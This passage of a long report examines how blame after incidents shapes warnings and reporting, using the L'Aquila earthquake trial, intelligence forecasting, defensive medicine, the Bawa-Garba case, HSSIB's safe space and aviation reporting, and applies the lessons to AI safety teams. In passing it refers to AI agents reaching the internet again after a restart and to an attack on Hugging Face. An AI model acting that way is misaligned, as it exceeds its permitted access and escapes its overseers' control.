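Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. If only three people attended a meeting and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm what a manager said there, the manager can probably guess who talked. It would be safer to let Apollo collect several accounts before approaching OpenAI, and to forbid OpenAI from trying to identify the sources.

An employee whom OpenAI has not approved can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo until the company knows about it. By contrast, an Anthropic employee can take a concern to METR much as she would to a colleague, provided she leaves out the model's design. She still depends on Anthropic's goodwill if a manager later objects, because SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR.

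## Warnings judged after the event: the L'Aquila earthquake and Iraq's weapons

It is too soon to know how OpenAI's dismissals will affect the warnings its staff give. Earthquake scientists in Italy and intelligence analysts in the United States were heavily blamed in public years ago. Like a safety team, they look for faint signs of rare events and advise the people who decide what to do. If a disaster follows, people reread those signs knowing the outcome.

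### What the L'Aquila trial was about

From January 2009, small earthquakes shook the region around L'Aquila, a town in central Italy, and by March residents were anxious. On 31 March a government advisory panel, the National Commission for the Forecast and Prevention of Major Risks, met to assess the danger. It concluded that a big earthquake was "unlikely", according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, publicly played down the risk. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

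In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many people believed the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Mackinnon (2014) still described the case that way two years later in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*.

The trial judge, Marco Billi, agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. According to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013), he faulted the seven for ignoring relevant studies and waging a "media operation" to reassure the public. He called their risk analysis "superficial, approximate and generic" (ZME Science, 2015). In his view, the reassurance led to deaths because many residents stayed indoors when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor.

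The plan to reassure the public seems to have come before the scientific assessment. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Department, had called the meeting. Rosen (2014) reports that prosecutors had a wiretap in which he described it as a "media move" to calm the public. Rosen adds that the wiretap also implicated him in spreading the idea that small tremors made L'Aquila safer by releasing energy. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

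Some seismologists defended the advice itself. *Keystone Cops*, a piece from the American earthquake-monitoring network PNSN, quotes a letter that put a resident's chance of dying in an earthquake that night at less than 1 in 100,000, even in the weakest buildings. That was far too low to justify an evacuation. But a family that spends one night in the car gives up much less than a town that evacuates, and may sensibly do so at a much lower risk. A risk can also rise many times over and still be below 1 in 100,000. So the figure is a good defence against the charge of not evacuating L'Aquila, but it does little to answer the charge that residents were misinformed.

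In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, according to Physics World. Italy's highest court upheld both rulings a year later. The outcome roughly separates the scientists who gave the advice from the official who spoke to the public. Enzo Boschi, one of the six, had challenged anyone to find a written or televised reassurance from him.

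Even so, Scientific American's opinion article *The L'Aquila Verdict* points out that nobody at the meeting was trained or assigned to explain its results to the public. The same problem can arise at an AI developer when managers summarise a safety team's findings in a launch announcement. Letting the team see and correct the summary before publication would protect the public and the team.

The psychologists Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, treat the convictions as a plain case of hindsight, writing that the court, knowing about the earthquake, claimed that the group should have known more than it did. This overlooks Billi's reasoning. But the outcome still mattered, because manslaughter requires a death, and without the April earthquake the same reassurance, based on the same evidence, would never have come to trial.

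### The alert in Garfagnana

The best-known sign that the trial changed later warnings comes from Garfagnana, a mountainous part of Tuscany. A magnitude 4.9 earthquake struck there on 25 January 2013, and smaller tremors continued all week. At 21:00 on 31 January, three months after the convictions, the Civil Protection Department warned the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana that strong tremors were possible. According to the timeline in barganews (2013), the mayor tweeted at 22:19 that residents should "sleep away from home", and then evacuated the historic centre. The mayor of nearby Barga issued his own advice twenty minutes later. Thousands of people were told to sleep in cars or schools, and hospitals and care homes moved their patients out, but no earthquake came.

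Franco Gabrielli, by then head of Civil Protection, called the alarm the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence. His spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, said in the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) that if a risk lay somewhere between zero and 40%, scientists would now report 40% even if they thought it was closer to zero. She blamed the decision to put scientists on trial more than the verdict. Her account is almost a textbook description of defensive warning, but it comes from someone who received the warnings, not from a scientist who gave them.

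Gabrielli's department also had a reason to blame the trial. It had passed on the warning, and the next day it stressed that the mayors had decided to evacuate. Stefano Gresta, who ran the national geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had affected scientists, but also thought that something had gone wrong when officials passed the message along that night. The earthquake six days earlier also gave everyone a reason to be careful, apart from the trial.

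A bigger problem for Gabrielli's explanation is that much the same thing had happened in Garfagnana on 23 January 1985. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto Garfagnana tweet Comune uscite di casa scossa non arriva* (2013) recalls that an alert on the national television news sent residents out of their homes. No earthquake came then either, and critics accused Civil Protection of raising a false alarm. Fear of the L'Aquila verdict cannot explain an alert issued 24 years before the L'Aquila earthquake. A convincing test of his explanation would need to compare how often similar tremors led to alerts before and after the trial, rather than rely on one night in 2013.

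False alarms do not always cause much hardship. Council staff in Barga brought out hundreds of plastic chairs at two in the morning, and one mother who had evacuated told the BBC that people did not really mind. Moving hospital patients on a January night is more serious, and residents might be less patient after several false alarms.

The trial may also have had the opposite effect and made experts say less. Gresta told the BBC that scientists now understood they must keep to their results and interpretations. Luciano Maiani, then president of the commission, said after the convictions that nobody could advise the state professionally under such pressure. Similarly, an engineer on a safety team might report that agents posted 40 messages on an internal service but decline to say whether the run should stop. Nobody could blame her for that report, but her manager would not have her judgement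 on the question that mattered most to him.

### September 2001 and Iraq

American intelligence agencies were criticized for opposite mistakes within a few years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics said that analysts had failed to link related pieces of evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, called the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction a "slam dunk". When the invasion turned up none, critics said that analysts had drawn connections the evidence didn't support.

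Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a cycle they call "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just missed something lowers its threshold for issuing an alert. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again and eventually misses something else.

The two psychologists use signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, to explain the problem. Two analysts can be equally good at telling unstable governments from stable ones and still make different mistakes. One has been punished for a miss, so he predicts a collapse at any sign of trouble. The other once raised a false alarm, so he waits for overwhelming evidence. As in the earlier threshold model, blame can quickly change how much evidence an analyst requires before giving a warning. To reduce both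 kinds of error at once, the agency needs better evidence or better methods.

This account is less secure as history. Tetlock and Mellers describe a possible cycle and call most of their curves speculative. They don't show that the analysts who assessed Iraq had lowered their threshold because of the 2001 attacks. Political pressure is another possible explanation, and it would call for a different remedy.

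Their more concrete example is information sharing. After 2001 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, partly to make agencies work together, and reformers pressed the agencies to share data. In 2010 a soldier stationed in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from a shared network, and WikiLeaks received them. The CIA had stayed off that network, and critics who had called this backward had to admit it looked wise. An AI developer could repeat this sequence if it missed a message board, responded by ordering that every agent transcript be circulated, and then dismissed somebody when the transcripts leaked.

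### Why knowing the result distorts a review

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether knowing how an event ended changes how likely that ending seems. He gave five groups accounts of unfamiliar events, including a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them to estimate how likely each of four endings had been. He told each of four groups that a different ending was the true one, and told the fifth group nothing about the ending. People rated an ending as more likely when they believed it had happened, whether or not it really had. They were largely unaware of this effect, and reviewers also usually believe they can set the result aside.

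Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues concluded from a 2025 attempt that the original was hard to replicate. Hindsight may therefore not distort every review by the same amount.

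The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would probably extend a heart patient's life by five years but killed 8% of those who had it. Students rated his decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The students had all the information the physician had, so they could learn nothing about his reasoning from the patient's death.

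Twenty students is a tiny sample, and each saw both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was larger, with the physician's decision scoring 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even the 44 participants who said that results should not count rated the decision higher when it had turned out well. The replication used only one story. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the study doesn't show whether success raised ratings or failure lowered them.

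One of its smaller findings is relevant to Reason's substitution test, in which reviewers consider whether a comparable colleague would have done the same. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether most people would have chosen the operation. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average answer was 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is modest, and the analysis was not planned in advance. But the finding suggests that the substitution test may not protect an engineer from outcome bias, because the result can also influence what reviewers think her colleagues would have done.

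A panel could avoid this by asking some of the engineer's peers to read her log up to her decision and say what they would have done, without telling them what happened next. That would be hard after an attack as famous as the one on Hugging Face, but easy for most incidents. A panel could also examine a few decisions that turned out well, since Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into those.

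They think reviewers should sometimes consider results. When a reviewer can't find out what someone knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, especially if the person has a reason to mislead the reviewer. This is another argument for keeping good records, because reviewers have less need to guess from the result if an engineer wrote down her reasons at the time.

### Scoring forecasts over many cases

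A single decision reveals little about someone's judgement, so Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to score forecasts over hundreds of cases. Analysts would attach a number to each forecast, and the agency would later compare the numbers with what happened. It could then test which training, staff and methods improved accuracy.

They also want rival camps to state in advance what evidence would change their minds. If politicians consider a missed attack much worse than a false alarm, they can say so publicly and set a lower threshold for acting, instead of pressing analysts to raise their estimates. Separating the two roles would have helped in L'Aquila, where scientists met to assess a risk but the officials who convened them wanted them to calm the town.

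Vague words make forecasts impossible to score, because "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, as *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes. Agencies have objected that numbers suggest more rigour than analysts intend, and that unique events such as the fall of the Soviet Union have no meaningful probability. Tetlock and Mellers concede part of the second point, since a 10% forecast is not necessarily wrong if the event occurs. But if events that an analyst puts at 10% happen half the time, something is wrong with her forecasts as a whole.

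Forecasts are *calibrated* if things given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Three engineers each assess the same 100 alerts, of which 10 turn out to be real problems. The last column gives each engineer's *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a real problem, 0 for a false alarm). Lower scores are better.

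| Engineer | Forecasts | Real problems | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% for all 100 alerts | 10 | 0.090 |
| Ben | 40% for 20 alerts, 2.5% for the other 80 | 8 and 2 | 0.068 |
| Carla | 90% for the same 20 alerts, 2.5% for the other 80 | 8 and 2 | 0.118 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but useless, because she can't tell anyone which alerts to investigate. Ben is also calibrated, and he separates the serious alerts from the rest. Carla separates them as well as Ben does, but she writes 90% when she believes 40%, perhaps because she remembers what happened to the last person who missed something. This exaggeration makes her score worse than Ana. Carla would look like the most vigilant of the three after one incident, but her exaggeration is obvious over 100 alerts.

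The best test of real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts determined what had happened. 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who gave every event the average probability.

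The analysts tended to be too cautious, particularly on hard or important questions. Events they put at 75% happened so often that the best correction raised those forecasts to 90%. Few of their forecasts were between 40% and 60%, whereas analysts who only wanted to protect themselves would have stayed close to 50%, so fear of blame alone doesn't seem to explain the caution. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts may even have benefited from having to defend their work to sceptical managers, but their study had no comparison group, so this is a guess.

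The Canadian study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. Adding them back with partial scores raised the average only to 0.090. A bigger concern is that the questions may have been easy. In a published reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that experts had rated their difficulty only after learning the answers. The study also did not test whether scoring forecasts improves their accuracy. Few agencies could repeat it because most do not track their own accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

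### Judging the method or the result

If results mislead reviewers, judging people only on their method seems natural, but it may make their forecasts less accurate. Psychologists have generally favoured this *process accountability* over *outcome accountability*, which holds people responsible for results, because anxiety about results can make people think less well. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament that randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for method, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for method were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Answering for both combined some of the benefits.

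This does less to justify blaming people for disasters than it may appear to. Forecasters in the tournament were judged on their average performance over many questions, and no single mistake could end their careers. An engineer whose manager judges her on one missed alert is also accountable for results, but her position is very different.

Under process accountability, people can follow a procedure without thinking. Tetlock and Mellers expect agencies under constant attack to build offices that display the right values and achieve little else. In 2011 they found no evidence that the analytical techniques every American trainee analyst had to learn made forecasts more accurate. Managers might also give high marks for method to analysts they agree with. Tetlock and Mellers propose checking whether analysts with high marks for method later prove more accurate. A safety team could test its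 alert checklist the same way and drop any step that makes no difference to accuracy.

### Why scores fail for rare disasters

Scores are least useful for judging forecasts of the rare, serious events that matter most. Suppose a developer carries out 1,000 test runs and one ends in a serious breach. An engineer who put the chance at zero every time gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0010. A colleague gave a 10% chance to ten runs, including the one that went wrong, and zero to the rest. Only she saw the danger coming, yet her score of 0.0009 is hardly any better than his. If she had said 30% for those ten runs, she would have scored 0.0013 and looked like the worse forecaster.

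Other scoring formulas can help a little. A logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty to the engineer who wrongly put the probability at zero, and a weighted score could count a miss more heavily than a false alarm. But with either score, the comparison between the two engineers would still depend on a single run. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about hypothetical forecasters whose only error is failing to predict World War III.

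Acting on a warning can also make it impossible to check whether the warning was right. If an engineer gives a run a 30% chance of a breach and her manager stops the run, nobody finds out what would have happened. Even when nobody intervenes, luck may be a large part of why nothing went wrong. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecast of a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces in the East China Sea. If the forecast period ends without a clash, the forecaster who gave it a high probability may have been wrong, or a junior officer may have decided not to fire.

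Safety teams can partly avoid this problem by forecasting smaller events that happen often and have clear outcomes. Whoever approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July could have written down the chance that agents would reach the internet again within a week. The agents did so by the end of the next day, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A few dozen such forecasts would show whether the people who approve restarts tend to be overconfident, without waiting for a disaster or blaming anyone for one. They would be less informative about kinds of attack that nobody had thought to forecast.

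## Hospitals: incident reviews and defensive medicine

One alert in Garfagnana can't show how far the L'Aquila trial changed Italian experts' advice. Medicine offers better evidence of the effects of blame, because some doctors treat both patients who can sue over their care and patients who can't. Researchers use the term *defensive medicine* for care that departs from sound practice mainly because of the threat of a lawsuit. Measuring it gives some idea of how strongly blame affects caution in a job where mistakes can kill.

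### What doctors report and what patients receive

In May 2003, during a volatile period for malpractice insurance, David Studdert of Harvard and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. According to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*, 824 doctors replied, a response rate of 65%, and 93% of them said they practised defensive medicine.

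Most of this was assurance behaviour, such as ordering extra tests or referring a patient to another doctor, and 92% of the doctors reported it. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used a scan or other imaging that the patient did not need. The other kind is avoidance. In the previous three years, 42% had taken steps to restrict their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who had complicated problems or seemed likely to sue. Avoidance may be the greater danger for an AI developer. If blame falls on whoever was watching a test when it went wrong, experienced engineers have a reason to stay away from the riskiest tests.

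The doctors with the least confidence in their insurance reported the most defensive practice. Fear may have changed how they treated patients. Doctors who were angry about their premiums may also have been more willing to tell a researcher that lawsuits were harming medicine, and a survey can't separate the two effects.

In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber avoided the problem by studying treatment instead of opinions. They used records from the US Military Health System, where the right to sue depends on who the patient is and where they are treated.

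| | Treatment in a military hospital | Treatment in a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty personnel | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Families and retirees | Can sue | Can sue |

Military hospitals may treat all patients differently. To account for this, the two economists took the difference between the two kinds of hospital for active-duty patients and subtracted the difference for families and retirees, who can sue in either place. For example, if care in military hospitals cost 8% less for active-duty patients and 3% less for the others, the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits would be five percentage points.

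Patients might also choose a hospital according to how ill they are. Frakes and Gruber dealt with this by studying 15 military hospitals that closed or became clinics during the period, because these changes sent patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. They report in an online appendix that, after a closure, people who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital were 23% less likely to receive inpatient care at one.

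NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports similar results from both methods. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The economists found no evidence that these patients did worse, so the extra tests given to patients who could sue may have had little benefit.

The published paper calls this evidence "suggestive", and the estimate varies with the sample. It was about 2% to 4% for conditions that patients could not put off treating, and about 4% to 13% when the economists added children and older patients. Active-duty personnel are also healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on a salary, so they may gain less from ordering a test.

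Two features of the system could make the effect look too small. Families who sue over care in a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor. And a doctor who sees both soldiers and their families may treat them in much the same way, whatever their legal rights.

### Why 93% and 5% can both be right

The survey counted the doctors who practised defensively, while the military study measured the amount of care. If 93% of doctors each ordered one needless test for every 20 useful ones, the total number of tests would rise by less than 5%.

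The two studies also covered different behaviour. Studdert and colleagues chose specialists who had unusual reasons to worry about lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber looked at all kinds of patients, but only those a hospital had admitted, so they could not see surgeons turning difficult patients away. A doctor also cannot always say why she ordered a scan, because she may have wanted to reassure the patient, follow her department's habit and protect herself all at once.

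Studies of other places are harder to interpret. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that hospitals admitted more low-risk patients where malpractice claims were more common. But both claims and admissions fell between 2008 and 2017, so some other change in medicine may explain part of the link. Many researchers have compared American states that limit lawsuits with states that don't, and *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* calls their results inconsistent.

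The military study remains the best guide, and it suggests that fear of liability has a modest effect on care overall and a much larger effect on testing. A safety team spends most of its time on the equivalent of testing. However, the study is of little help in predicting how an engineer would act if she expected to lose her job over one missed warning, because even a doctor who loses a lawsuit usually has insurance and goes on working.

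### Hadiza Bawa-Garba and the fear of writing things down

Reviewers rely on what people wrote down at the time, but a criminal case in England made many doctors reluctant to write about their mistakes.

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician in charge of his care that day, had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague. Her consultant was away teaching for part of the day, and a computer failure delayed blood results. She was slow to recognise how ill Jack was. She later briefly stopped his resuscitation because she had confused him with another child, but this did not cause his death.

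A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. A medical tribunal then suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court struck her off the medical register, which shocked the profession, according to Bevan Brittan's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018). In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It held that the tribunal was answering a different question from the jury, and had been entitled to consider the failures around her when deciding whether she could practise safely again. She was later allowed to return to work.

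British doctors write notes reflecting on their work as part of their training, to work out what they could have done better. The jury never saw the reflective statement in her training portfolio, according to the organisation that defended her, but many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections against her. She had chosen to show some of her reflections to the tribunal, as evidence that she had learned from her mistakes.

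The government asked a surgeon, Sir Norman Williams, to examine the effects of such prosecutions. His report, *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2018), shows that the fear of prosecution far exceeded the risk. Since 1994, prosecutors had charged 47 health professionals over the deaths of 38 patients. Courts convicted 23 of them and later overturned four of the convictions. Since 2013, the prosecution service had been involved in 151 suspected cases, of which seven had led to a prosecution and 16 were still undecided. But an investigation is an ordeal even if it never leads to a trial.

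The GMC could legally demand the reflective notes of a doctor it was investigating. Williams heard no suggestion that it had ever done so, and the GMC said it never would, but some doctors had still stopped writing reflections. Employees deciding what to put in writing consider what their employer or regulator could do with it, and a statement that it has no such plans may not reassure them.

Williams therefore recommended removing the power. He rejected keeping reflections out of court altogether, because no other profession had that protection and it would seem to put doctors above the law. Surprisingly, the GMC complained that he had missed a chance to promote learning by not making reflections legally privileged, according to Ward Hadaway's *Williams rapid review*.

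Williams also recommended ending the GMC's right to appeal against its own tribunal. The GMC had appealed in 25 of 559 hearings and lost only two of those appeals in court, and Williams agreed that it had not misused the right. The BMJ's *The Williams Review* (2018) reports the GMC chair's defence that 17 of 18 appeals concerned sexual misconduct or dishonesty. But another public body could bring almost the same appeals, and Williams thought doctors' mistrust of the GMC was discouraging them from learning from errors. The government accepted his recommendations, but ending the right of appeal required a new law, and the GMC still had the right in 2024.

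Guidance came sooner, in September 2018, when the GMC and the medical colleges advised doctors writing reflections to leave out details that could identify a patient, concentrate on what they had learned, and record the facts of the incident elsewhere. A reflection written this way is less useful to a prosecutor, but also to a colleague trying to reconstruct what the doctor was thinking.

### Who may see what an employee said

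Hospitals in England now review incidents under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which replaced an older system in the autumn of 2023. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) attributes the change to broad agreement that the old system did little to encourage learning. The framework covers near misses as well as harm, and gives hospitals more freedom to choose which events to investigate fully. But it is a policy, and it gives staff no new legal protection.

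A national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), can offer that protection in its "safe space". English hospitals also owe patients a *duty of candour*, which requires them to tell a patient or family when care has caused significant harm, apologise, and report what they find out. In the United States, a 2005 law protects *patient safety work product*, broadly the information hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organisations and those organisations' own analysis.

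| | Who may see a statement | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| English hospital review | Reviewers and managers; families receive the findings | There is no special protection, and a court or coroner can demand the statement |
| HSSIB's safe space | HSSIB, and outsiders it needs for the investigation | To deal with a serious continuing danger, to pursue offences against the investigation itself, or by High Court order |
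| Duty of candour | The family must receive the relevant facts, though not necessarily the statement | The duty requires disclosure and gives no protection |
| US work product | The hospital and its patient safety organisation | Mainly if everyone identified consents, or if a judge privately finds important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere |

HSSIB can compel people to speak, but in return their statements are protected. The *Health and Care Act 2022* makes it an offence for anyone who works at HSSIB to knowingly leak a protected statement, and the police can't use their ordinary legal powers to seize one from HSSIB. Ministers can add exceptions for kinds of material but not for a particular incident, so they can't remove the protection from one hospital's files just because it is in the news.

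An early draft of the law would have let investigators pass on evidence of criminal activity or professional misconduct, as Williams noted, but the final Act allows this only for offences such as obstructing HSSIB or leaking its material. A prosecutor in a manslaughter case would have to apply to the High Court for HSSIB's material, and the court must decide whether the interests of justice outweigh the harm to safety and the risk that future witnesses will say less. Coroners must also apply to the court, though the government first planned to give them access, according to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*.

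The safe space covers only what HSSIB holds, so a family can still ask the hospital for the medical records. It also covers few investigations. About 1,000 maternity cases a year fall outside it, according to Medical Protection's *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?*. A midwife involved in one of those cases might easily assume that it protected her. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Contrasting the duty of candour and the safe space* describes a case against Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in which claimants won access to investigation material.

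An administrative change may be a bigger threat to HSSIB's independence. In 2025 Penny Dash, who reviewed patient safety bodies for the government, recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government agreed. Even if the legal protection survives the move, a nurse may be less willing to confide in an investigator whose colleagues could prosecute her hospital.

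The American privilege is broader in that it covers a hospital's routine reports as well as a few national investigations. But it doesn't cover the patient's medical record, and Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that it doesn't cover reports that state law already requires. The law also forbids a hospital to punish someone for reporting in good faith, but a nurse may still face discipline for the mistake she reports, as with OpenAI's policy.

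### Why more reports may not mean safer care

Legal protection does little good if nobody acts on staff reports. Carl Macrae, a researcher on safety and organisational learning, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied aviation's reporting systems without the parts that made them work. Hospitals collected as many reports as possible and treated the number as a measure of safety, but put too little effort into investigating them. He wanted hospitals to focus on reports that revealed new or poorly understood risks.

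A small South African evaluation shows why incident counts are hard to interpret. *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services* found that 16 hospitals and clinics reported 577 incidents in 2023, with totals ranging from 0 to 148 per facility. Some of the difference must reflect size, since most reports came from hospitals. But the clinic with no reports could be very safe, or its staff could be afraid to report. Clinicians did say they worried about blame.

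The best figures on unreported harm come from the inspector general of the US health department, whose staff look for harm in patients' records and then ask hospitals whether they knew about it. In 2012 the inspector general found that hospitals had failed to record 86% of harmful events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes the 2025 update, which covered 266 events among patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had recorded about a third of these events and missed 49%, and the status of the other 16% was unclear.

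Fear of punishment explains only part of this underreporting. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not think the event counted as harm, and in another 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Protecting staff from punishment would not have produced those reports, but a clearer definition of a reportable event might have. The engineer who mistook a blocked connection for a software update likewise didn't know she had something to report.

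Even when hospitals recorded patient harm events, they investigated few of them and made improvements after fewer still, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported five of the 15 recorded events that government rules required them to report to outside authorities. Fifteen is a small number, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

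*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) says the evidence is clear that current incident reviews don't effectively reduce preventable harm. That may be too strong, because harm rates also depend on how ill patients are and how hard researchers look for errors, and the rates might have been higher without the reviews.

There is also no good evidence yet that England's newer approach works better. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026), which compares older and newer investigation reports in mental health care, notes that few researchers have studied whether an investigation leads to changes that reduce harm. A report that blames the system instead of a nurse is probably fairer to the nurse, but its effect on patient safety depends on what the hospital changes.

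### Telling patients and paying them in Michigan

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate patient injuries promptly, tell patients what it found, and offer compensation when poor care was responsible. It continued to defend care it considered reasonable. Lawyers had long warned hospitals that such openness would invite lawsuits.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the programme was fully in place. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. The typical claim took just under a year to resolve, down from about 16 months. The hospital's spending on compensation and its legal costs also fell by more than half.

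The programme may not account for all of the improvement, because the study compared a single institution before and after the change, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. Later results from Massachusetts hospitals were more modest, with better trends in some measures and little change in others. Still, neither study found the surge in lawsuits that the lawyers had feared.

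Unlike many hospitals, Michigan employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could admit an error and pay for it without first deciding how much a particular doctor owed. An AI developer whose model damages someone else's system can similarly tell the victim and pay for repairs before deciding whether any employee was at fault. The hospital's success with lawsuits doesn't show that staff reported more errors or that fewer patients were injured, because the Michigan study measured neither.

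## Aviation: reports protected from punishment

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach but missed the mountain. That crew told its airline, but nobody told TWA. The crash led to the best known of the aviation reporting systems that Macrae thinks hospitals copied badly.

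### The warning that stayed inside one airline

High winds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), a controller cleared the flight for the approach when the plane was 44 miles from the airport, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain thought this allowed him to descend to 1,800 feet immediately. He noticed a 3,400-foot minimum on his chart but decided it didn't apply because he wasn't on that part of the route. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet.

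United Airlines operated the October flight, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Earlier that year the airline had begun inviting its pilots to report hazards, anonymously if they wished, and had promised not to punish them. The crew reread the chart after landing, realised they had descended far too early, and reported it.

The airline then contacted the control tower at Dulles and went over the approach with several of its other pilots. They all read the chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and only sent a reminder to its own crews. In effect, it had applied Reason's substitution test and was falsely reassured. These pilots were presumably reading the chart at leisure, while the October crew had expected a different approach and had to review the chart in flight.

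A warning to TWA might not have been enough, because TWA already knew about the ambiguity. In July 1970 it had written to the FAA that pilots and controllers might disagree about what such a clearance allowed, and that the result could be disastrous. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December but cancelled it six months later. The US Air Force had raised a similar concern in 1967. However, a report from a crew that nearly hit a mountain is harder to set aside than a complaint about wording.

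### Why the reports go to NASA

Witnesses told the Safety Board's hearing that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA set up its own reporting programme in spring 1975, but few people used it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the distrust to an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions. The FAA withdrew that scheme's promise of immunity after about a year, then abandoned the scheme because so few reports came in.

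In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which also does aviation research, took over the job and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA helps pay for. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, the FAA had recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA couldn't fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and it had no regulations of its own to defend.

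Reports increased about tenfold. The FAA had also offered to waive penalties under its own programme, so the increase suggests that people care who receives their reports as well as whether they are protected from penalties. But pilots' and controllers' organisations had also begun recommending the system to their members, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

### What happens to one report

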